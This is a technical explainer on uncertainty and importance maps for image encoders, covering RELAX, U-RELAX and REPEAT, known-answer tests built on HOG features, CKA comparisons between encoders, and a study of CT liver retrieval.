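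For soft-edged masks at $p = 1/2$, the effective number of masks showing a pixel is about $0.69N$ instead of $0.5N$ if the similarity depends only weakly on that pixel. For a map from 3,000 masks, dividing the RELAX variance by 2,080 and taking the square root therefore gives an approximate standard error.

### A background in the variance

Like the importance score, the variance has a background value. A region that the extractor ignores always gets the variance of the similarity over all masks, because its visibility does not affect the similarity. C therefore gets 0.157, the variance over all eight masks. A and B have lower values because showing them keeps the similarity high, so it varies less.

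A region can also have a higher variance than one the extractor ignores. In the earlier example of a dog, a ball and a wall, the extractor responds to the ball only when the dog is hidden. The variance is 0 for the dog, 0.016 for the ignored wall and 0.021 for the ball. When the ball is visible, the similarity depends on whether the dog is too. A variance above the background can indicate that a region's effect depends on what else is visible, which is useful to know but isn't the same as uncertainty about the region's importance.

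The formula gives the most weight to masks that show a region, but Wickstrøm and colleagues justify the formula by considering masks that hide it. They argue that hiding an informative region lowers the similarity by varying amounts, and that a large variation means the explanation is uncertain. In the three-region example, the variances among masks that hide each region would be 0.050 for A, 0.200 for B and 0.157 for C, which makes B the most uncertain.

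The published definitions don't agree on the order either. In the preprint, Wickstrøm and colleagues defined the uncertainty as the variance of the product $sM$, but gave a sample formula that estimates something else. The journal version changed the definition to match the sample formula, which still uses the undivided importance:

| Definition | A | B | C | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
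| Preprint, variance of $sM$ | 0.226 | 0.169 | 0.164 | A |
| Journal equation, undivided importance | 0.114 | 0.104 | 0.121 | C |
| Pseudocode, divided importance | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.157 | C |

The preprint's definition is the right one for estimating the sampling error of an undivided score, because dividing it by $N$ gives the squared standard error. The published maps use the pseudocode's version.

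Those maps mostly match what the example would lead us to expect. In a photograph with one bird in the foreground and another in the background, all three ResNet-50 encoders gave the nearer bird high importance and low uncertainty. Uncertainty was slightly higher for the farther bird and higher still for the rest of the picture. A photograph of three elephants showed a similar pattern, with very low uncertainty on the one in front. An encoder that ignored the scenery would produce the same pattern, because ignored pixels get the background variance. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that the importance estimates are more reliable for the animals than for the scenery.

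### Deleting the uncertain pixels

U-RELAX, the filtered version of RELAX in the earlier comparisons, sets the importance of high-variance pixels to zero:

$$\bar R'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \bar R_{ij} & \text{if } \bar U_{ij} < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is a constant $\gamma$ times the mean or median variance in the image. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the median with $\gamma = 1$ in their main experiments.

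In the three-region example, the median is 0.076, which is B's variance. B isn't strictly below it, so U-RELAX deletes B along with C, although the extractor uses B. B is just below the mean, 0.079, so a mean threshold would keep it. In a real image, the median rule deletes half of the pixels as uncertain however many masks we use, even if we know every score exactly.

The evidence for filtering is mixed. The table shows monotonicity (the removal test that relies on a separate classifier) and the relevance rank score on PASCAL VOC, both in percent. ViT is a vision transformer trained with labels, and MAE is one trained without labels to fill in missing patches.

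| Encoder | Monotonicity, RELAX | Monotonicity, U-RELAX | Rank, RELAX | Rank, U-RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 18.3 | 23.6 | 70.2 | 64.7 |
| SimCLR | 20.2 | 22.9 | 69.8 | 63.3 |
| SwAV | 21.3 | 18.3 | 69.1 | 59.5 |
| ViT | 17.7 | 24.9 | 70.0 | 65.3 |
| MAE | 15.4 | 23.7 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Monotonicity improved for four of the five encoders but worsened for SwAV. The rank score fell for all five. The pointing game score barely changed, for example from 86.6% to 86.4% for the supervised ResNet-50, and rose slightly for MAE on PASCAL VOC. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that filtering removes pixels near the edges of the labelled objects, which lowers the localisation scores but may make the map clearer to people.

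The gains in monotonicity may come from deleting unimportant pixels rather than from using the variance. Important pixels tend to have low variance, so deleting the high-variance half may work much like deleting the least important half. A fair control would delete the same number of the least important pixels, ignoring variance, and run the same test.

The results are also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.95 reduced monotonicity from 23.6 to 17.9 for the supervised ResNet-50 and from 22.9 to 12.8 for SimCLR. Both scores at 0.95 are worse than those without any filter. This suggests that the variances in an image lie close together, so a 5% lower threshold deletes many more pixels.

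### Ten maps instead of one

REPEAT is based on the observation that a pixel's score can be imprecise even when there is no doubt about whether the pixel is important. Wickstrøm and colleagues give the example of two pixels that both score 5.6, one with an uncertainty of 0.1 and the other 1.2. If scores above 2 count as important, both pixels are almost certainly important, but a variance map would mark the second as uncertain.

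REPEAT treats importance as a yes-or-no variable and estimates how often the answer is yes:

1. Compute $K = 10$ importance maps of the same image, each with about 1,000 new masks.
2. In each map, call a pixel important if its score is at least the map's mean, $\tau$.
3. Average the answers, weighting each "yes" by the pixel's score.

For map $k$, the answer is $I_{ij}(k) = 1$ if $\bar R_{ij}(k) \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. The importance and its uncertainty are then

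$$\bar p_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_{ij}(k)\,\frac{\bar R_{ij}(k)}{A(k)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar U_{ij} = \bar p_{ij}\,(1 - \bar p_{ij})$$

where $A(k)$ is the highest score in map $k$. The uncertainty formula is the variance of a yes-or-no variable with probability $\bar p_{ij}$. It is 0 at probabilities of 0 and 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at one half.

Which regions count as important depends on the threshold. In the three-region example with 1,000 masks per map, REPEAT labels A important and B and C unimportant in almost every run. B's uncertainty is therefore about 0, yet its label is wrong for most users' purposes, because the extractor does use B. Adding two more ignored regions lowers the threshold, which is the mean score, from 0.752 to 0.685. B's score of 0.724 is now above it, so REPEAT labels B important just as consistently, even though only the amount of background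 has changed and the extractor is the same.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the mean, used as a threshold, with three standard thresholding algorithms, using AlexNet on PASCAL VOC. Localisation scores hardly differed, ranging from 0.704 to 0.708. The mean was the most robust, meaning that its maps changed least when the image changed slightly (0.211 against 0.363 for the worst threshold, where lower is better). These scores are a reasonable basis for choosing a default threshold, but they don't establish which pixels should count as important.

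### What the weights do to the probability

Without the weights, $\bar p_{ij}$ would be the share of runs in which a pixel counts as important. Wickstrøm and colleagues add the weights so that users can still rank the important pixels. With them, $\bar p_{ij}$ is no longer the probability that a pixel is important, and $\bar p_{ij}(1 - \bar p_{ij})$ no longer measures how often the pixel's classification changes between runs.

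In the picture with two extra ignored regions, B is above the threshold in practically every run. Its weight is 0.724/0.947 = 0.764, so REPEAT gives it an importance of 0.764 and an uncertainty of 0.180, which is high given that the maximum is 0.25 and B's label almost never changes.

In real RELAX maps the distortion is usually much smaller, because the background score is high. In the ResNet-50 map with scores from about 0.79 to 0.81, every weight is at least 0.975, so a pixel that is always important has an uncertainty of at most 0.024. Subtracting the mean similarity first is sensible, but it would remove this protection. B's weight would fall to 0.138/0.362 = 0.382 and its uncertainty would rise to 0.236. Another base method could have the same effect. Wickstrøm and colleagues also ran REPEAT with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and an ignored region has a Shapley value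 of zero instead of a high background score.

The simple remedy is to report both the unweighted share of "yes" answers and the average score. Even the unweighted share is a rough estimate with ten runs, since a pixel with a true "yes" probability of 0.74 would still get ten out of ten about 5% of the time. The share also describes individual maps made with 1,000 masks each, whereas the final map combines ten of these and should be more stable than any one of them.

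### How REPEAT performed

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps instead of the importance maps. The table shows their results with 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower is better in the last.

| Test | RELAX, ResNet-50 | REPEAT, ResNet-50 | RELAX, ViT | REPEAT, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | −0.08 | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
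| Detecting satellite images | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.973 |
| Detecting clothing images | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Complexity | 10.82 | 9.97 | 10.82 | 9.99 |

The randomisation test measures how much more complex the uncertainty map becomes when random weights replace the trained ones. REPEAT was the only method with a positive score. That makes sense, because a random network should give a flatter importance map, in which many pixels move above and below the mean from run to run. But the test compares only the maps' complexity. RELAX's variance map could change completely and still score near zero, so its score of −0.08 doesn't show that the map is independent of what the encoder learned.

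Complexity is the entropy of the uncertainty map, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the uncertainty. A uniform map of 50,176 pixels has an entropy of 10.82, the same as the figure reported for RELAX. RELAX's variance map must therefore be almost constant within each image, which fits the sensitivity to $\gamma$. REPEAT's score of 9.97 equals the entropy of a map spread evenly over about 43% of the image. A more concentrated map is easier to read, but complexity does not measure whether it marks the right pixels.

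The detection tests mix ordinary photographs with images from a different dataset and use each image's total uncertainty to separate them. A score of 1 means that every unfamiliar image has a higher total than every ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. RELAX's score of 0.000 means that every satellite image had a lower total than every ordinary photograph. Anyone who knew this in advance could reverse the sign and get a perfect detector.

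Both methods' results may have the same cause. A satellite picture of fields may have no region that stands out, so any visible half resembles the whole. The similarity then varies little between masks, which keeps RELAX's variance low, and the importance map is nearly flat, which makes REPEAT's labels unstable. If this is right, REPEAT detects images without a clear subject and would also flag an ordinary photograph of a lawn.

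The clothing images, from the FashionMNIST dataset, support this suspicion. They are small pictures on black backgrounds, and with ViT their uncertainty was almost always lower than that of ordinary photographs. Wickstrøm and colleagues think that the large black areas were consistently unimportant and lowered the total. But with ResNet-50 the clothing images scored 0.999 despite the same black areas, so the explanation is incomplete.

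REPEAT's uncertainty also helped detect poisoned images, which carry subtle patterns meant to spoil an encoder's training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its detection score was between 0.84 and 0.87, whether 10% or 90% of the images were poisoned. Total importance scored 0.56 to 0.62, little better than guessing. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect that masks disrupt the pattern and make the importance of poisoned pixels fluctuate. They compared only these two outputs of REPEAT, so we don't know whether a simpler detector would do as well.

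REPEAT's importance maps are less robust than RELAX's. On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-50, both methods had a localisation score of 0.86, but small changes to the image altered REPEAT's maps far more (0.22 against 0.01). This is because a threshold can turn a tiny change in score into a jump between zero and nearly one. In a test with AlexNet, using 30 maps instead of 10 reduced this sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.12 but took three times as much computation.

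The ResNet-50 and ViT in the main tests were both trained to classify ImageNet with labels, so the results are weaker evidence about encoders trained without labels, like SimCLR or DINOv3.

*UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) studies unstable SHAP explanations for classifiers of medical images from pathology, ophthalmology and radiology. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates the evidence for a claim (belief) from the degree to which the evidence fails to rule it out (plausibility). A similar approach could help with embeddings, because REPEAT's formula gives the same uncertainty for ten "yes" answers out of ten as for a thousand out of a thousand.

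### Which measure to report

The right measure depends on what someone plans to do with the map:

| Decision | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Whether to use more masks | Standard error of the scores, next to the range of scores in the map |
| Whether one region really scores higher than another | Standard error of the difference between their scores |
| Whether to highlight or crop a region | Unweighted share of runs above the threshold, with the threshold and number of masks |
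| Whether a region's effect depends on other regions | Variance between masks, next to the variance over all masks |
| Whether an image is unlike the usual ones | REPEAT's total uncertainty, after checking its direction on known examples |

The bootstrap, a standard technique, can estimate most of these without ten separate maps. A program that has stored the 3,000 similarities and can regenerate the masks draws 3,000 mask-similarity pairs at random, with repetition, and recomputes the map. Doing this a few hundred times shows how much each score varies and how often each pixel crosses the threshold, without running the encoder again. The bootstrap also correctly handles the difference between two regions' scores, whose errors aren't independent because the same masked copies contribute to both.

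None of these measures accounts for the effect of grid size and fill, so even a map with tiny standard errors is worth recomputing with other settings before relying on it for a decision with serious consequences.

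## Explaining hand-crafted features: histograms of oriented gradients

We know every step of the computation for histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), so we can work out what an importance map should look like and compare it with the map RELAX produces.

### How HOG works

Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, designed HOG to help a linear classifier find people in photographs. The usual version has four steps:

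1. **Gradients.** For each pixel, subtract the brightness of its left neighbour from that of its right neighbour, and do the same vertically. The two differences form an arrow, the gradient, whose length shows how sharply the brightness changes and whose angle shows in which direction. Opposite directions count as the same, so angles run from 0 to 180 degrees.
2. **Cells.** Divide the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each pixel adds the length of its gradient to one of nine direction bins, each 20 degrees wide, or splits it between the two nearest bins.
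3. **Blocks.** Group the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2. Each block has 4 × 9 = 36 numbers.
4. **Normalisation.** Divide each block's vector $v_b$ by its length, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$u_b = \frac{v_b}{\sqrt{\|v_b\|^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

A 224 by 224 image has 28 by 28 cells and therefore 27 by 27 = 729 blocks, so the embedding has 729 × 36 = 26,244 numbers. An interior cell belongs to four blocks, an edge cell to two, and a corner cell to one.

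Dalal and Triggs found that fine gradients, many directions, fairly coarse cells and careful normalisation in overlapping blocks all mattered for detecting people. The same sizes are still in use. *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) combines HOG with colour histograms to recognise targets, and its 1,764 HOG numbers match the formula's result for a 64 by 64 picture. That system also uses a common refinement called L2-Hys, which caps every number in a normalised block at 0.2 and then normalises again. The cap strengthens the weaker directions, so a block whose only non-zero entries are 0.98 and 0.2 ends up with two equal entries. The calculations below leave out this refinement.

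### What a similarity map should show

If every block has length one, the whole embedding has length $\sqrt{729} = 27$. The cosine similarity of an image and its masked copy is then

$$s(h,h') = \frac{1}{27 \times 27}\sum_b u_b \cdot u'_b = \frac{1}{729}\sum_{b} s_b$$

where $s_b$ is the similarity of block $b$ in the two images. Every block has the same weight, however strong its edges are. Suppose blocks had only two numbers, and a strong outline gave (30, 40) while a faint wallpaper pattern gave (0.3, 0.4). Both become (0.6, 0.8) after normalisation, so the wallpaper counts as much as the outline.

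Exactly flat blocks are an exception because they have no gradients, so they remain zero vectors and contribute nothing. A nearly flat block usually counts in full. *Empirical Risk Minimization with $f$-Divergence Regularization* (2026), which uses HOG in a numerical experiment, sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store is 0.0039, or 39 times that constant. If the histograms add up the gradients, slight compression noise in a clear sky can therefore give a block almost full length. A larger constant would suppress such blocks. With $\varepsilon$ equal to the length of $v_b$, the normalised block has length 0.707 and counts half as much as a full one.

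The constant $\varepsilon$ also matters for masked copies. Dimming a block evenly to a tenth of its brightness turns (30, 40) into (3, 4), which normalises to the same (0.6, 0.8). The normalised block changes only when its gradients become small enough to be comparable to $\varepsilon$. A black block becomes a zero vector, which shortens the copy's embedding, so the similarity is no longer a simple average over the blocks. If 324 of the 729 blocks survive intact and the rest are black, the similarity is $\sqrt{324/729} = 0.667$, although only 44% of the blocks survive.

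### The gradients that a mask adds

Multiplying an image $I$ by a mask $M$ changes its gradients in two ways:

$$\nabla(MI) = M\,\nabla I + I\,\nabla M$$

The first term is a weakened copy of the original gradient. The second is a false gradient that appears wherever the mask changes and is stronger where the image is brighter.

A hard black edge across a surface of brightness 0.5 creates a brightness difference of 0.5, as strong as a sharp outline. RELAX's soft masks change from hidden to visible over about 37 pixels, and HOG compares pixels that are two apart, so the false difference on the same surface is at most about 0.027 in each direction. But these weaker differences cover much more of the image. When half of the cells in RELAX's grid are visible, the mask is flat at a given point only if the four nearest grid values are equal. This happens one time in eight, so the other seven-eighths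 of a masked copy contain false gradients.

The table shows what happens at a point that the mask dims by half, assuming the false gradient is at right angles to the real one.

| Part of the image | Brightness difference | After dimming | False difference | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp line | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 6° |
| Moderate texture | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 29° |
| Faint texture | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 70° |

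With bins 20 degrees wide, the sharp line stays mostly in its original bin, and its block keeps a similarity of about 0.95. Both textures leave their original bins completely. Soft masks can therefore replace a texture's direction in HOG without hiding the texture.

Other fills also cause problems with HOG. Blur weakens gradients, but normalisation scales them up again, so the outline of a blurred object can survive. Noise fills a hidden block with gradients in all directions, which produces almost the same HOG features as fur whose hairs point every way. A block with a single line through two of its cells has a similarity of only 0.24 to noise, so a map made with noise would assign more importance to lines than to fur. *HOG-WAM* (2026), which trains robot policies to predict the HOG of future camera frames, computes those targets from clean frames only, because added noise disturbs gradients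 directly.

### The cord and the iron rod

Wickstrøm and colleagues applied RELAX to HOG on two photographs from PASCAL VOC and compared the maps with those for two trained encoders, SimCLR and SwAV. In the first photograph, the maps for both encoders concentrated on a cat in the centre. The HOG map was more spread out, with much of its emphasis on a cord running along a staircase. In the second, the encoders' maps concentrated on a bird, while the HOG map highlighted other regions, including an iron rod and a tree in the background.

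Wickstrøm and colleagues explain that HOG uses gradients, so sharp lines like the cord have a big influence on the embedding. The derivation supports this within a block, where the strongest gradients determine the direction of the vector, but not between blocks. A vertical cord 2 pixels wide, lying inside one column of cells, takes up 0.9% of the image's width but passes through 54 of the 729 blocks (7.4%), and it can dominate all of them. Once it does, making the cord ten times stronger changes nothing, and a block of cat fur still counts as much as a block containing the cord.

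The derivation leads us to expect the spread-out map. If the whole photograph has some texture, a cat that fills a tenth of it accounts for roughly a tenth of the blocks, and nothing in HOG gives those blocks extra weight. The emphasis on the cord needs another explanation. Its surroundings may have been flat enough to contribute little, which would depend on $\varepsilon$, but Wickstrøm and colleagues don't state its value or the cell and block sizes they used.

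Another possibility is that the masks caused it. When a false gradient dominates a block, all the block's votes go to one direction. A fur block with votes spread evenly over the nine directions still has a similarity of 0.33 to such a block, but a block whose only line points in a different direction has a similarity of 0. Covering the line therefore lowers the similarity more than covering the fur, so the line scores higher. This explanation would fit a cord and a rod better than a tree, and it would mean that the effect comes from the masks as much as from HOG.

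Wickstrøm and colleagues also say that the two examples give insight into why HOG performs worse than deep networks, but two pictures can't establish that. The paper doesn't report HOG scores on a larger sample or test whether the images with spread-out maps are the ones that HOG-based classifiers get wrong. A spread-out embedding needn't be a disadvantage, because a classifier trained on it can give the cord's blocks no weight. Pedestrian detectors also apply HOG to a window around each candidate person, which leaves out most of the background.

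Explaining HOG's performance means studying it together with the classifier. Bristow and Lucey (2014) did this in *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?* for linear support vector machines, the classifiers usually paired with HOG. They show that using HOG is like giving a classifier trained on pixels more capacity and a built-in prior. They attribute the good results to products of nearby pixel values, and preserving only such local interactions gave surprisingly accurate pedestrian detection and expression recognition. Showing why HOG does worse than a deep network would require a similar experiment that changes one property at a time and measures recognition.

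### A test with a known answer

Unlike with a trained encoder, we can calculate the correct map for HOG. The trick is to hide gradients instead of pixels:

1. Compute the gradients of the original image once.
2. Hide a cell by deleting its votes from the histograms, which adds no false gradients.
3. Score each copy by its average block similarity, counting an empty block as 0.
4. Calculate exactly how much revealing each cell raises this score, averaged over all combinations of the other cells.
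5. Estimate the same quantity with random masks and compare.

The exact calculation looks impossible, since 784 cells have $2^{784}$ combinations. But if pixels vote only in their own cell, each block depends on just four cells and so has only 16 combinations. The whole image needs 729 × 16 = 11,664 block similarities. (Cosine similarity over the whole embedding doesn't separate in this way, because every block affects the copy's length.)

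Take a cord that runs vertically down a wall. In a block of evenly textured wall, the similarity is $\sqrt{k/4}$ when $k$ of the four cells are visible, and revealing one cell raises it by 0.217 on average. In a block that the cord dominates, it passes through two of the cells, and revealing one of these raises the similarity by 0.5. Revealing either of the others does almost nothing. Adding up the four blocks that each cell belongs to gives the correct map:

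| Column of cells | Textured wall | Perfectly flat wall |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns from the cord | 0.87 | 0 |
| Next to the cord | 0.43 | 0 |
| Containing the cord | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Next to the cord | 0.43 | 0 |
| Two columns from the cord | 0.87 | 0 |

On the textured wall, the score peaks clearly at the cord and dips on either side, but RELAX's masks are too coarse to show this. The score around the cord, averaged over five columns (about the width of one cell in RELAX's grid), is 0.92, only 6% above the rest of the wall. On the flat wall, the cord still stands out after averaging. So if a RELAX map strongly highlights a cord on a visibly textured wall, the masks are a likely cause.

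Repeating step 5 with ordinary pixel masks would show how much the fill distorts the map. A simpler check is to brighten the image by adding the same amount to every pixel, without exceeding the maximum. The gradients don't change, so neither does the HOG embedding. Where the brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the false gradients become 3.5 times stronger, so RELAX's map can change. Hiding gradients instead of pixels would give identical maps for the original and brightened images.

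Another check uses a picture with faint stripes in one half and stripes with ten times the contrast in the other. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the two halves should score the same, so a method that highlights edges just because they are strong would fail.

The test can also include gradient methods. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) expresses HOG as a sequence of network layers, so standard software can compute how the embedding responds to each pixel. Passing the test is only limited evidence that a method works on trained encoders. HOG's blocks are small and fixed, so it can't test whether a method correctly handles an encoder that combines information from opposite corners of an image, as a vision transformer can.

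### Other features with known mechanisms

The same approach works for other hand-crafted features, though the expected results vary by feature. SIFT also normalises histograms of gradients, using eight directions and blocks of 4 by 4 cells, so its maps should behave much like HOG's. Local binary patterns record whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than the pixel itself. Uniform dimming leaves these comparisons unchanged, but a black area still contributes to the embedding because all its pixels get the same code and add to that code's count.

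Scattering features measure how strongly an image responds to small wave patterns of different sizes and directions, then average the responses over an area. Without further normalisation, doubling the contrast doubles these responses. A sharp line should therefore count for more than a faint texture, which is the opposite of the prediction for HOG. An explanation method that gives the same map for HOG and scattering features is wrong about at least one of them.

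Scattering can also provide a test case closer to a trained encoder. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) build a texture classifier that starts as an exact scattering transform, then train it while limiting how far its weights can move. They don't test importance maps, but one could compute them at several stages of training. We would know what the first map should show, and later maps should change gradually as the network moves away from the original algorithm.

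Earlier researchers mostly studied hand-crafted features by turning the vectors back into pictures. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) does this for HOG in under a second per image and mentions similar work on SIFT and local binary patterns. A reconstruction shows what information the vector retains, but not how much each image region contributes to the similarity between two vectors.

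### Using HOG to explain a trained encoder

HOG can also help explain other embeddings. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) found that CLIP embeddings of human and AI-generated paintings separate along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Asperti tried to predict each painting's position along these directions from its HOG numbers to find out what visual information the directions reflect.

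| Information used | Variance explained, first direction | Variance explained, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| All HOG numbers, linear model | 30% | 32% |
| All HOG numbers, small neural network | 39% | 41% |
| The same, with positions shuffled across the image | 4% | 16% |
| HOG averaged over the image, linear model | 6% | 5% |
| Scattering features, small neural network | about 60% | about 60% |

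The arrangement of edges matters, since shuffling or averaging removes most of the signal. An importance map couldn't reveal this, because it shows where an embedding gets its information but not whether that information is about edges, colour or something else.

Being able to predict a position doesn't prove that CLIP uses the same information, however. Asperti therefore altered the paintings slightly to change the predicted position and checked whether their actual CLIP embeddings moved too. Along the first direction, they moved by 0.010 on average with the linear HOG model and by up to 0.020 with scattering, against 0.079 when he optimised CLIP directly. (The printed figure for HOG with a small neural network is 0.09, more than for CLIP itself, and may be a misprint for 0.009.)

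HOG also captures differences between whole collections of photographs. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a classifier given only pictures of the HOG directions identified which dataset an image came from with 79.9% accuracy, close to its accuracy with the original images. With SIFT keypoints, its accuracy was 65.2%. The HOG pictures show stronger gradients as brighter, so they keep the differences in edge strength that block normalisation removes.

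## Comparing encoders whose outputs agree

People usually check whether two encoders have learned the same thing by comparing their accuracies on a downstream task, calculating an index of how similar their sets of embeddings are, or comparing the embeddings directly. Two encoders can pass all three checks and still use different regions of every image.

Suppose a hospital's software prints a code at the top left of every scan (region A) and repeats it at the bottom right (region C), with the organ in the middle (region B). One encoder returns the embedding (2A, B) and another returns (2C, B). Because A and C always match, the two encoders return identical embeddings for every scan the hospital has made. Any classifier trained on these embeddings would make the same predictions with either encoder.

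Their importance maps are different. If each region counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the RELAX scores minus the mean similarity are:

| Region | Encoder (2A, B) | Encoder (2C, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, code at top left | 0.362 | 0 |
| B, organ | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| C, code at bottom right | 0 | 0.362 |

These encoders give different outputs only for images that separate A from C. If a new scanner prints only the bottom code, the first encoder returns (0, 1) and the second returns (2, 1). Random masks create such images because they often hide one corner and show the other. The maps can therefore reveal a difference that would never appear in a test on ordinary scans, however large.

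### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common index of representational similarity. It measures whether two encoders treat the same pairs of images as alike. Let $X$ contain the first encoder's embeddings of $n$ images, one per row, and let $Y$ contain the second encoder's. After subtracting the mean from each column, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

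where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We can get the same number by making a table for each encoder with the dot products of all pairs of centred embeddings. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the tables are proportional, and it doesn't change if we rotate one encoder's embeddings or multiply them all by the same number. The two encoders can have embeddings of different lengths.

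The two hospital encoders produce identical embeddings on ordinary scans, so their CKA there is 1. CKA can also be high when the embeddings differ on ordinary images. If A, B and C vary independently from image to image with equal spread, the encoders (3A, B) and (3A, C) have a CKA of 81/82, or about 0.988. The shared value 3A dominates the index, even though the encoders' second values come from different regions.

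A low CKA doesn't show that encoders use different regions either. Under the same assumptions, encoders with outputs (2A, B) and (A, 2B) have a CKA of 8/17, or about 0.47. Both encoders use A and B, and a linear classifier could recover the same information from either one.

Measured CKA values also depend on which layers are compared. In *INSPIRE*, Alharthi, Mehmood and colleagues (2026) compared self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet. SimCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins had almost the same accuracy with a linear classifier, between 62.9% and 63.2%. The CKA between any two of these three was 0.50 to 0.52 when averaged over all pairs of layers. When only layers at the same depth were compared, the values for all the methods in the study were between about 0.61 and 0.95.

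### Birds, elephants and prototypes

Wickstrøm and colleagues' RELAX maps for the photograph of two birds show that the nearer bird is important to the embeddings from the supervised encoder, SimCLR and SwAV. The bird behind it has some importance for the supervised encoder and SwAV, but little for SimCLR.

The maps for the three elephants are similar. All three encoders use the elephant in front and give little importance to the one standing in shade. The supervised encoder and SwAV give some importance to the remaining elephant, but SimCLR gives it little or none.

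SwAV's maps highlight several regions in both pictures. Wickstrøm and colleagues say this is hard to explain, but they conjecture that SwAV's prototypes are responsible, because different parts of an image may match different prototypes. The maps don't test this conjecture, and the supervised encoder also responds to the second bird and the third elephant, though it has no prototypes. SwAV's published training method also uses small crops of each image, which could have the same effect. Testing the conjecture would require training networks with and without prototypes on the same data and crops, then comparing their maps on many images.

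Møller and colleagues used NEM-U to compare the same kinds of encoder, plus DINO, the first in the series that led to DINOv3. In a photograph of several animals, the supervised encoder's mask covers the ears and face of one animal, while DINO's covers all the animals completely. The masks for SwAV and SimCLR include the main animal and some background, but SwAV's is more narrowly focused. The RELAX examples suggested the opposite, although both studies took their SwAV and SimCLR networks from the same software library.

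With one or two photographs, such a reversal could easily be chance. However, Møller and colleagues also measured the complexity (entropy) of both methods' maps on 1,000 images from each dataset. We can convert these figures into the share of the image that an evenly spread map with the same entropy would cover:

| Encoder | RELAX, PASCAL VOC | RELAX, MS COCO | NEM-U, PASCAL VOC | NEM-U, MS COCO |
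|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 82% | 82% | 24% | 30% |
| DINO | 77% | 77% | 50% | 38% |
| SwAV | 85% | 86% | 36% | 29% |
| SimCLR | 80% | 81% | 44% | 23% |

With RELAX, SwAV has the widest maps on both datasets, which fits the bird and elephant examples, and DINO has the narrowest. With NEM-U, DINO has the widest maps, and the order of SwAV and SimCLR depends on the dataset. The two methods may both be right, because they measure different things, but a claim such as "SwAV uses more of the image than SimCLR" depends on the explanation method as well as the encoders.

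In this comparison, DINO is a vision transformer and the other three encoders are ResNet-50s, so any difference between DINO and the others could come from the architecture or the training method.

### Finding livers by their kidneys

A medical study shows how an encoder can give the right results using unexpected regions of an image. Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues (2022) built a search system for abdominal CT scans in *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval*. A doctor submits one slice of a scan, and the system returns the five slices with the most similar embeddings.

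The comparison covered three versions of a ResNet-50. The first was trained only on ImageNet photographs. The second was trained further on CT slices with SimSiam, which pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. The third was trained like the second, except that the range of tissue densities visible in each copy also varied. A narrow range shows mainly the liver and a few other organs, while a wide range shows more of the body, so the network learns to give both views nearly the same embedding.

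The public dataset provided 131 labelled scans, and from each they took five slices with liver and five without. They used 100 scans for training and 31 for testing. The paper gives 1,310 training slices, but that is the number for all 131 scans. They also tested the encoders on 10 labelled scans from a Norwegian hospital. Precision is the share of retrieved slices that match the query in showing or not showing liver. Overlap is the relevance rank score of the RELAX maps, with the outline of the liver as the target. For the second and third versions, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of five training runs.

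| Training | Precision, public | Overlap, public | Precision, hospital | Overlap, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.4% | 5.0% | 80.7% | 4.3% |
| Plus SimSiam | 87.7 ± 1.0% | 13.6 ± 2.5% | 84.1 ± 2.3% | 17.5 ± 4.0% |
| Plus SimSiam and density ranges | 89.1 ± 1.3% | 16.2 ± 3.1% | 85.1 ± 1.7% | 17.5 ± 3.0% |

Training on CT slices clearly moved the maps towards the liver. The extra effect of the density ranges is less certain, because the gain in overlap on the public scans is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the hospital scans show no gain. Even the best overlap, 16%, is low. A random map would score the liver's share of the slice, which the paper doesn't report, so it's hard to know how far above chance 16% is.

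The example maps are more informative than these averages. For one query, the ImageNet encoder's maps highlight the spine and ribs, and two of the five retrieved slices contain no liver. The researchers suspect that a network trained only on photographs responds more strongly to the hard edges of bones than to the soft borders of organs. In an example from the version trained with density ranges, all five retrieved slices contain liver, but the maps highlight the kidneys.

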